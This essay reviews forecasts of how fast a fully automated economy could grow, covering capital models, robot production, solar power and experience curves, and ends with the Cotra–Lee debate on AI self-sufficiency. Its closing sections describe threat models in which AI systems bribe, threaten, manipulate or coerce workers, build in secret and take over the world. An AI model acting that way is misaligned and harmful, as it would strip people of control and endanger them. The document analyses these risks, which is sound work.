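While robots are still scarce, AI systems could direct people through physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in a Forethought note that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | A firm's best workers produce 1.5–2 times as much as its average worker |
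| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over move to physical work |

The product is twelve, which they round down to ten. In the forum version they suggest it could happen "within a few years".

The first two gains partly overlap, because top firms tend to employ better workers. A threefold gain from better organisation also looks high. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about twice as much as one at the 10th from the same labour, machinery and materials. The gap between an average plant and a top one must be smaller. If better organisation gave a 1.5-fold gain instead, the total would be sixfold.

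Equipment is a bigger problem. Binder's growth rates for different operating hours imply that American industry could produce roughly a third more with its existing equipment on emergency schedules, and about twice as much if the machines never stopped. A tenfold increase would therefore take either far more equipment or methods that get several times as much from each machine. A reader of Forethought's post complained that it ignored the factors of production and Amdahl's law, the rule that the overall gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the parts that aren't sped up. The complaint is fair for power stations and steel mills, where output depends mostly on equipment, but weaker for building sites, where crews often wait for materials or instructions.

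AI direction may matter most for building the first robot factories and gearbox plants sooner. Binder also expects people to move into factory work at this stage. Investors would bid up the prices of machinery and other physical goods, so making them would pay better, and underused factories would add shifts.

### Growing an automated sector from almost nothing

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder starts with a simple model of the changeover. Investors put a fraction *f* of the existing economy's yearly output *Y* into fully automated factories, which reinvest everything they make. The automated sector's capital *K* then grows from its own output and from outside investment:

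d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

If it starts from zero, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*fY*/*g*) × (exp(*gt*) − 1)

Let *k* be the capital needed per unit of yearly output. The automated sector produces as much as the old economy, and so doubles total output, when *K* reaches *kY*. Solving for the time gives

time to double = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

With *g* at 0.6, *k* at 2 and *f* at 13%, the automated sector produces 9% as much as the old economy after one year, 25% after two and 55% after three. Its output matches the old economy's shortly before the end of the fourth year. The automated sector grows quickly throughout, but for the first two years it is too small to change total output much.

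| Share of output invested (*f*) | *g* = 0.6, *k* = 1.7 | *g* = 0.6, *k* = 2 | *g* = 0.6, *k* = 3 | *g* = 0.3, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 5% | 5.1 years | 5.4 years | 6.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 1% | 7.7 years | 8.0 years | 8.7 years | 13.7 years |
| 0.1% | 11.5 years | 11.8 years | 12.5 years | 21.3 years |

Investing a hundredth as much delays the doubling by less than eight years when *g* is 0.6, because the automated sector soon funds most of its own growth. Halving *g* delays it longer, especially when investment is small.

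Binder gives about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%, which fits a ratio of capital to annual output, *k*, of roughly 3. He describes his value as the approximate ratio in today's US economy, but his own figures give lower ratios. His estimate of all fixed assets, $50 trillion, is about 2.6 times US GDP in 2017, and the $34 trillion of productive capital in his accounts is about 1.7 times. A *k* of 3 is also too high for the automated sector. To grow at 0.6 a year from its own output, the sector must produce at least 0.6 units a year per unit of capital, so *k* can't be more than about 1.7. Correcting *k* would bring Binder's doubling times forward by about a year.

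His upper figure for *f*, by contrast, is too high. Americans spend about 13% of GDP on structures, equipment and housing, but much of that replaces worn-out trucks, roofs and power lines. Diverting all of it would leave these without replacements. If *f* is 5%, the doubling takes about five years.

### Why electricity takes longest to double

The formula assumes the old economy can meet all of the automated sector's demand. Binder drops this assumption in a second model, which divides the US economy into 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each sector's equipment to use and how much new equipment to build. No sector can produce more than its equipment allows, and new investment can use only what remains after supplying current production, replacing worn-out equipment, and keeping consumption and net exports at today's levels. A computer then finds the choices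 that lead soonest to the mix of industries that grows fastest.

On that route, machinery and metal production double within months. Both are small today, so expanding them takes modest amounts of labour and material, and machine tools can make more machine tools. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, take longest because they are already large and need a lot of buildings and equipment for each unit of output. Binder uses utilities to measure the whole economy because every industry needs energy.

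| Utilities output, compared with today | Free labour, current hours | With robot and computing costs, current hours | With those costs, emergency utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With emergency utilization, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the mix of industries is nearly right, and growth is close to its long-run rate.

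These times assume that new plants start producing immediately. Binder estimates that realistic delays would average 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital, which pushes the first doubling to about four years. That figure leaves out the costlier mining and energy that slowed growth in his headline estimate. His sector data also don't capture backlogs for individual products, such as gas turbines, whose makers had sold most of their output through 2028. Electricity could therefore take longer than four years to double, particularly if the first power projects had to wait for turbines.

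Demolishing existing buildings and equipment to reuse what they contain would barely speed up growth. Binder lets the planner do this and finds that it saves a few months at most. Most of that capital is in use, and a house contains little that a factory needs. Davidson and Hadshar, however, expect reusing existing plants to speed up early robot production. Both can be right, because car plants can switch to making robots, much as they switched to aircraft in 1942, but this would not produce more electricity.

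Binder mentions two other simplifications. He assumes that builders have mastered automated construction from the first day, which makes his estimates too fast. He also starts from the present US economy, which makes them too slow, because companies would probably have built many robots and power plants before full automation. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

### Robot numbers

Binder projects more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, with emergency utilization and a price of $30,000 each. In the long run, their number doubles about once a year. The table uses that rate for the years in between and counts each robot as four workers, as Binder does.

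| Years after full automation | Robots in use | Equivalent in workers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to about 10 million | up to 40 million |
| 4 | about 20 million | 80 million |
| 5 | about 40 million | 160 million |
| 6 | about 80 million | 320 million |
| 7 | about 160 million | 640 million |
| 8 | about 320 million | 1.3 billion |

By the fifth year, robots would do about as much work as all the people now employed in the United States.

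Binder finds these numbers broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's estimates, but his imply at least twice as much production. Going from 20 to 40 million robots means making 20 million in a year, while Denain and Rivière consider 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years. The gap is wider still because their estimate covers every country and Binder models only the United States, which has about a quarter of the world economy. If gearbox supply grew no faster than they expect, the United States might reach his robot numbers a few years later than he projects.

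### Would people save that much?

If consumption stays at today's level in Binder's model, the share of output invested passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. He accepts that no real economy would hold consumption flat for that long, so he also limits that share. The times below are for utilities output, and they assume emergency utilization and consumption that never falls below today's level.

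| Share of output saved | No construction delay: 2 times, 4 times | Half-year delay: 2 times, 4 times | One-year delay: 2 times, 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4, 3.8 years | 4.1, 6.0 years | 5.6, 7.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6, 4.5 years | 4.3, 6.6 years | 5.8, 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8, 6.6 years | 5.3, 8.5 years | 6.7, over 10 years |

If half of output is saved and new capital takes half a year to arrive, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Saving more than about 70% of output makes almost no difference, because machine makers and builders can't expand any faster.

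American private investment is about 18% of GDP, so even the bottom row requires a large change. If people saved a fifth of output, the first doubling would take just under six years with no construction delay, and perhaps seven with a half-year delay. China invested more than 40% of GDP for two decades, but its government then controlled the banks and kept household spending low.

Economists often work out how much people would choose to save with a model named after Frank Ramsey. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder applies it to an economy that could grow at the rate *g* if it reinvested everything. The growth rate people would choose is

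(*g* − *ρ*) / *η*

Here *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. Binder cites estimates of *η* between about 1 and 2. With *g* at 0.59, *ρ* at 0.1 and *η* at 1.5, the economy grows at 0.33 and doubles in 2.1 years. Binder's own example gives 0.32. If people feared that a war or an AI disaster might soon destroy their savings, *ρ* could be much higher. At 0.3, growth would fall to 0.19 and doubling would take 3.6 years.

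Binder doubts that any such formula can predict saving in an economy changing this fast, and he expects competition to push saving up. Suppose two countries start at the same size and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Companies would face the same pressure. Income would also shift from wages to the owners of machines, who tend to save more, although governments could tax the owners and give the money to people who would spend it. A saving rate between 30% and 50% seems plausible without a military race, and a higher one with it.

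### Would anyone want the output?

A reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day, arguing that growth can't outpace the growth in people's demand for things, at least while people stay in control. Another reader answered that arms races and projects to remake the world could create demand with no upper limit. The first reasonably replied that these are particular scenarios, not the normal course of an economy.

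Ordinary wants would probably create enough demand to absorb the growth in output for the first decade. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. In the case where half of output is saved and the delay is half a year, energy production reaches four times today's level after 6.6 years and would take roughly another three years to reach ten times.

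A third reader worried that robots would push wages down while the boom pushed up energy prices and interest rates, leaving people who had lost good jobs unable to repay their debts. That could cause great hardship, and Binder too expects prices of physical goods to rise at first. But the drop in household spending would not necessarily slow the build-out, because it would free steel and workers for new factories. Investment would stop if investors no longer expected anyone to buy what those factories eventually made. Chinese developers similarly built fewer solar farms in 2026 once the returns looked worse.

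### How much slow adoption matters

New technologies often take decades to spread. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants around the motors. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AGI to spread faster than earlier technologies, because adopting it would be more like hiring skilled workers than installing a new machine.

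The comparison with skilled workers suits office work better than factory work. Binder answered doubts about robot dexterity by saying that engineers would redesign workplaces for machines, but the need for that kind of change slowed the adoption of electric motors. The seeding model provides a better argument for his view, because owners of old factories could ignore robots for years without stopping others from building new automated ones. Their reluctance would lower *f*, but halving *f* adds only a little over a year to the doubling time.

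Slow permits, trade barriers or a lack of sites would slow growth more, because they would hold back the automated factories themselves and so lower *g*. With 1% of output invested and *k* at 2, halving *g* from 0.6 to 0.3 delays the doubling from 8 years to nearly 14. Governments might also impose such limits on purpose.

### Economists who expect small gains

The best-known estimate of small gains comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk on the subject, gives his prediction as 0.07% of extra growth a year. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu starts from studies suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy. He estimates that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. AI would cut the cost of those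 tasks by about 14%, so

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to around 1%.

The arithmetic seems sound for small changes, and it explains why an impressive technology can have a modest effect. For a large effect, AI has to do tasks more cheaply than people, and those tasks have to make up a large part of the economy. Even if AI halved the cost of half of all work, multiplying the share of work by the saving would give a gain of 25%, or a little over 2% a year for ten years.

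Acemoglu rejects the premise that AI will soon do nearly all work. Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. That is a serious weakness in a forecast of what AI will do by 2034, but Acemoglu was not trying to estimate what would happen after full automation. His multiplication also wouldn't work for that period, because it measures a one-time saving and leaves out machines that build more machines. If full automation came in 2040, Acemoglu could be roughly right about the decade to 2034 and Binder about the years after 2040.

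Economists who accept the premise mostly get fast growth from ordinary models. Epoch AI's review explains that in standard models of research-driven growth, doubling every input more than doubles output, because a larger economy produces more inventions. Once machines supply the labour, all the inputs can grow along with output, and growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

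Sceptics can accept these models but doubt that automation will ever be complete enough for them to apply. Jones and Tonetti forecast slow acceleration because people would still have to do some tasks, and Epoch AI gives regulation as another reason for doubt. Both arguments are stronger objections to Binder's timetable than Acemoglu's estimate is, because they would apply even if AI systems became far more capable than they were in 2023.

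## How much faster better methods and new technology could make it

Binder's estimate that the economy would double in about a year assumes that robots would work the way Americans did in 2017. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, and full automation would make labour cheap and borrowing expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he works out how fast an automated economy could grow if producers changed their methods but used only technology that industry already has or once had. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

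| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Without offices, and with older methods for the goods that are easiest to compare | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Without offices, with older methods for more goods, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | under 5 months |

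All these rates assume emergency utilization and the short construction delays that Binder expects from AGI. They don't account for higher mining and energy costs, which lowered his earlier estimate by about a tenth when he included them.

### Offices, cabs and managers

Binder is most confident about the gain from removing what only human workers need. The largest item is office buildings, which he removes entirely, along with the rent firms pay for them. It is hard to see why a robot steel mill would need offices. He also cuts a tenth of the cost of trucks and factory buildings to account for drivers' cabs, toilets and locker rooms. Legal and accounting services are harder to divide, because an automated firm would still need audits but not a payroll department, so he removes a share that he calls a crude estimate.

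Better management would add less than the differences between today's factories suggest. An American factory at the 90th percentile of its industry typically produces roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average one. Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to problems AGI could fix, such as poor management or outdated software. The rest reflects differences in location and pricing, as well as errors in the data. He assumes that half of the improvement would save only labour, which would already be cheap, so only the other half, which also saves equipment and materials, would speed up growth much.

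### Machines built to wear out sooner

Companies today buy durable equipment because borrowing costs them only about 5% a year. If the economy doubled every year, its output would grow a billionfold over the 30-year life of a machine. The machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of that time, so building it to last would waste materials that could have gone into another machine.

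Suppose a durable machine costs $100 and lasts 20 years, while a flimsier one does the same work, costs $60 and lasts five. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $10 a year, half in interest and half in wear, and the flimsy one costs $15. If the money could earn 60% a year elsewhere, the durable machine would cost $65 a year and the flimsy one $48.

The gain in growth is smaller than the saving on the purchase price, because the cheap machines need replacing more often. In the one-product economy described earlier, which grows at 0.6 a year, equipment that was a fifth cheaper but wore out twice as fast would raise growth to 0.7 and cut the doubling time from 14 months to 12.

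The size of this gain in the real economy is uncertain. Binder asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, but he says no measurements support its answers. By those estimates, cheaper capital alone would raise growth from 0.68 to nearly 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings and other structures. Some parts leave little room for savings. For example, a foundation still has to carry its load, and a power line needs enough metal for its current.

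### Why 1947 would suit robots better than 2017

Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% as much as the workers they replace. At that price, producers would often do better with more labour and less of other equipment. Economists commonly assume that the amount of capital a firm uses per unit of labour varies with

(price of labour / price of capital)^*σ*

where *σ* measures how easily one replaces the other. If labour fell to 8% of its old price relative to capital and *σ* were 0.5, firms would use only 28% as much capital for each hour of labour. In Binder's version, half of all sectors cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half. But economists measured *σ* from small changes in wages, so applying it to a fall of 92% is little better than a guess.

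The historical accounts are better evidence, because factories actually used the methods they record. Binder calculated the Von Neumann growth rate for past American economies, treating labour as free, and found that it has more than halved since 1947. The rate fell despite great technical progress because companies spent those decades replacing workers with machines. A steel mill that once employed fifty people might now employ five, but it needs far more equipment for each tonne of steel. Output per worker rose while output per unit of capital fell, and only output per unit of capital matters for growth when labour is free.

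An automated economy could choose the best methods from each period. Binder models this as if 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 were five islands, each using its own methods. Only the 2017 island can build robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity, but not construction or business services, which differ too much between periods. A computer then finds the fastest-growing combination, which takes most heavy materials from the oldest islands and most machinery from 1987.

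Binder thought only 97 of the 398 sectors were similar enough to compare across at least some of these years. He compared tonnes or kilowatt-hours in the clearest cases, but for others, mostly machinery, he had to use inflation-adjusted sales, which may miss improvements in quality. He also assumed that plants in every period had as much idle capacity as in 2017. If American factories were busier in 1947, this assumption would exaggerate how fast the old methods could grow. The more cautious result of 1.12 a year is therefore easier to believe than the 1.84 at the top of his range.

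Older methods would also require more of the hands-on work that is hardest for robots. Doing that work would take more robots, which would worsen any early shortage of gearboxes. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder wrote that he had found no reliable figures for China but would expect somewhat faster growth there than in the United States, because Chinese industry uses more labour.

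### Solar panels that last one year

The estimate of four to eight months relies on today's mix of fuels. If the world doubled its output every six months on that mix and emissions kept pace, the emissions would add a degree of warming in a little over three years. Switching to today's solar panels would avoid that warming but would cap growth at 0.64 a year, because the panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them. An economy that doubled in months without fossil fuels would need energy equipment that took much less energy to build.

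The fourth part of the series designs such a system, allowing for decades of engineering. Most of the saving comes from using less material. Better smelters would not help much, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics permits. An ordinary panel has glass and a metal frame so that it can survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panel only has to last a year, so it is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that work when half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

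A square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. Including batteries, converters and 1,000 kilometres of power line raises that time to 10.4 days, and the line and converters account for nearly two-thirds of the total. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again, which wastes almost half the electricity but uses very cheap materials.

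Factories also take energy to build. Binder's aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62. The cell must therefore run for about 16 days before it has handled as much energy as went into building it. Over a long life, that cost would be trivial. But in an economy growing at the rate *g*, the average age of equipment is only 1/*g*, so faster growth leaves each factory less time to spread the cost. Binder's limit on growth works out to

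*qg*² + *pg* = 1

where *p* is the payback time without factories and *q* measures how much energy the factories add. For the system with batteries and a long power line, *p* is 10.4 days and *q* is 154 square days. That gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days, or 16 once Binder includes the time needed to process materials and build the plants.

| Solar system | Payback without factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
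|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Even if materials spent up to twelve days in transit between steps, the shortest doubling time would still be between about ten days and a month. With factories as capital-intensive as today's, the system with batteries and a long line could double in 32 days, not counting any delays.

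Nobody has built this system. Researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. Claude also helped design the panels and estimated how light each factory could be. Large errors in individual parts seem likely, but together they would have to make the payback time about 35 times longer to match that of today's panels, which is about a year.

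Reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskites contain, would run out at about five times the world's present energy use. Binder thinks that the world could extract iodine from seawater and that panels without caesium should be possible. Starting from today's energy use, eight doublings would take about four months at 16 days each, and panels would then have to cover most of the world's land.

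### What could still hold the economy back

These doubling times are a limit for energy alone. Even with free energy, machine tools and steel would become the slowest part of the economy to grow, and the whole economy would double only every five or six months unless producers also found better ways to make everything else.

Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with cheap solar power. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose long supply chains are much harder to analyse from basic physics. Chips look especially difficult. If the economy doubled every month and a fab took a year to build, with spending spread evenly over that year, the fab would effectively tie up about 500 times as much capital as one that opened instantly. An economy that needed new fabs for its robots could not double monthly unless builders finished them within weeks. Binder offers no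 design for such a fab, so his solar calculation shows only that energy need not prevent the economy from doubling in weeks.

### Learning from experience

Companies usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An experience curve describes this improvement, on the assumption that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates from several industries.

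| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer chips | 0.2 |

If robots and other machines became twice as easy to make, the same effort would produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to take between one and five doublings of the number of robots. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before. If the growth rate doubles once for every *n* doublings of the stock, a stock that has grown *N*-fold grows *N*^(1/*n*) times as fast as at the start. The table applies this formula to an economy that initially doubles once a year.

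| Doublings needed to halve the cost (*n*) | Years until output doubles monthly | Growth in the stock by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 12-fold |
| 3 | 4.0 | about 1,700-fold |
| 5 | 6.6 | about 250,000-fold |

The evidence for these curves is mixed. The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that did not publish its raw data. The figures for the whole economy, agriculture and chips relate costs to research spending instead of units produced, so Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that research would double whenever the number of robots did. Humanoid prices in early 2026 fell only about 9% per doubling of shipments. At that rate, halving the cost would take about seven doublings.

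Halving the cost of machines would also not double the growth rate if plants still took as long to build, because construction time limits growth more as growth speeds up.

Davidson and Hadshar also calculate how much room there is for learning. They estimate that people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025 and that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion, a billion times as many. If the doubling time started at one year and the cost halved every three doublings, the number of robots would be doubling every few hours before it reached 100 trillion. If the cost halved every five doublings, the doubling time would fall to a few days, and if the cost halved with every doubling, it would fall to less than a second. The last result is absurd, which suggests that the curves must flatten out long before then.

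They acknowledge that this leaves out factories and infrastructure, which may improve more slowly with experience. The omission matters a lot because those industries are already large, so they have less room to grow. The land allows only about eight doublings of energy use, or roughly a 250-fold increase. If steel mills and power plants could grow only that much and halved their costs every three doublings, their doubling time would fall from a year to about two months. If each halving took five doublings, it would fall only to four months. Using energy more efficiently would leave room for further growth, but experience curves alone are weak evidence that an economy could double in days.

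### Would a superintelligence learn faster?

A reader of the Forethought post argued that these curves reflect human learning, and that a superintelligent AI would need fewer doublings to halve a cost. A co-author replied that learning ten times as much from each robot would be like having built ten times as many. The industry might then start doubling every month with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion, but afterwards costs would fall along the same curve.

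The reader answered that understanding can replace trial and error altogether. Engineers who know physics can build a working rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author conceded that an AI might keep finding improvements after humans had run out of ideas. Binder likewise expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and their inventions to transform production. If he is right, past industries are a poor guide to how quickly costs would fall, though new inventions would still need factories.

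### Smaller machines and living things

Making machines smaller can also speed up production. A machine half as long in every direction has a quarter of the surface and an eighth of the mass. If it takes in material through its surface at the same speed, it can process its own weight in half the time. A reader of Binder's series applied this to a machine shop that copies itself. By his estimate, shrinking everything to a fifth of its normal size, running day and night and using shorter-lived equipment would reduce the doubling time from about a year to five weeks. The tiny shops could later build full-sized ones. He noted that some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, doesn't speed up this way.

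The last of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages is nanotechnology. They use living things to estimate how fast self-copying machines could eventually multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions two flies can become about 200 adults in eight days. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. From these cases, they conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, which they treat as roughly the fastest possible speed.

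One reader asked why the growth rate of living things was treated as a maximum, since evolution has no reason to find the fastest possible design. Vehicles, for example, can go faster than cheetahs. The objection is fair, because living things show only that a certain speed is possible, and engineers might do better.

But living things that multiply that fast do something very different from running an economy. Flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, which is a little like a factory receiving finished parts. Algae come closer to starting from raw materials, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or form large, stable structures. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that fruit flies, unlike computers, can't follow arbitrary instructions. No organism or machine has multiplied this fast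 while also making steel, chips and power lines.

Another reader suggested combining the two abilities by growing tissue quickly in small, fly-like creatures, then merging it into large animals that could build ordinary factories. The merging would resemble a caterpillar becoming a butterfly, but metamorphosis rearranges the tissue of a single insect, and no known organism merges thousands of bodies into a larger one that can do industrial work.

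The limits in Binder's solar calculation would also apply to nanotechnology. If an economy based on it stored power overnight and sent it across a continent, the batteries and cables would need about as much material as any others, and doubling would still take weeks. If it did everything where the sunlight fell, only the thickness of the panels would matter, and Binder says he can't rule out the energy supply doubling in several days. No one has built a general-purpose system of this kind, so there are no measurements of how fast the rest of such an economy could grow.

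## How a fast automated build-out could threaten people

An economy that doubled every year, let alone every few weeks, could threaten people in two ways. AI systems might pursue aims of their own, and people would have little leverage over them if the machines could run without human workers. Or the machines might obey orders perfectly, but get them from one government or company that had outgrown all the others.

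### AI that no longer needs people

If every person died tomorrow, AI would not last long, because power plants would soon shut down and nobody would repair them or replace failed chips. An AI system that killed everyone today would therefore also destroy itself. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

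Such a population would first need robots to maintain its data centres and power supply. It could add copies for a while by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and build the data centres and power plants to run the chips. Over many doublings, the population would also have to find new materials as old ones ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

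This milestone depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI system with the skills to run every power plant could still shut down after a plague if people had been doing the physical work. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. She thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten. She bases these estimates on judgement rather than a model.

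### Why Lee expects it to take decades

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagrees with her in the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* His median estimate for when AI becomes self-sufficient is 50 years from now. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases much of his case on how slowly simpler robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee blames some combination of engineering work, repairs and thin profit margins. He expects that after the first humanoid robot that truly matches a person, it will take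 another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

That looks slow compared with Denain and Rivière's estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year within three years of robots learning to do most manual work. But their estimate starts from robots that can already do that work, and Lee doubts that such robots are near. He shares Brooks's concerns about touch and adds that a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week. Factories making 10 million robots a year would keep about 50 million in use if each lasted five years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it.

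Cotra thinks today's humanoids are of little use mainly because their software is poor. If so, companies will already have many robot bodies in production when better software arrives. She also thinks very capable AI might skip conventional robots by developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this might work but expects it to take decades.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, meaning skills that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answers that companies could train AI systems on this work while the specialists were still there, since demand for chips is high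 enough to make automating it profitable. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could also learn by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Her first answer seems stronger for chip fabs than for the thousands of less profitable industries that supply them, a problem that the interviewer, Clara Collier, raises. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would do most of that work, so her forecast depends heavily on how general robots become.

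Lee thinks the last 1% of tasks will be the hardest to automate. A company can often use a machine bolted to the floor for nearly the whole job and pay a person to bring it parts or fix it. That is cheaper than developing a robot that needs no help, so companies might keep doing it for a long time. He says he would change his mind if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, even if their hands were poor, because factories could adapt their equipment to them. The rapid growth in humanoid shipments partly supports Cotra's view, but robots that greet customers are weak evidence of whether robots can run a mine.

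### How many people AI would still need

Cotra and Lee both find it useful to ask how many people would have to keep working for the AI population to survive. Cotra guesses the number today is in the tens of millions. She wants researchers to map every step in making and powering AI, count the people at each step, and track the total as it falls.

The number of people an AI system needs matters because people can refuse to work. A strike by tens of millions of engineers, miners and electricians could shut AI down, but an AI system that needed only a thousand people might be able to bribe or threaten that many. Those people might not need specialised skills. In one scenario that Cotra describes, unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them. Davidson and Hadshar expect similar AI-directed labour at the start of an industrial explosion, when people would already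 have practical and financial reasons to work that way.

Lee agrees that this stage could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he rejects the small estimates of how many people it would need. He thinks the total would be well above thousands and possibly in the tens or hundreds of millions, because people would be needed in so many different places. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable.

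In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also describes milestones well beyond bare survival. She asks what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it.

| Milestone | What would happen without people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall drastically, but for the first time not to zero |
| Parity | Output would fall less than it would without the AI systems |
| Supremacy | Output would rise, because people were only getting in the way |

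AI has reached supremacy in chess, where a person can add nothing to the best programs. It has not even reached adequacy in farming, because tractors don't plant wheat on their own.

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and would not be very surprised if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. The production milestones would come later, mainly because companies would have to build and install the machines. Adequacy in production is roughly the same as self-sufficiency. By the time of supremacy in production, she expects that every country will depend entirely on an automated military and that taking over the world would be trivial for AI systems that wanted to.

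### Taking control before becoming self-sufficient

AI systems' dependence on human workers protects people better against extinction than against losing control. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for important physical work. They could manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. People also need electricity for their own homes and hospitals, so most would keep running the power plants whoever was in charge. Governments have often ruled workers who could have brought them down with a joint strike but did not manage to organise one.

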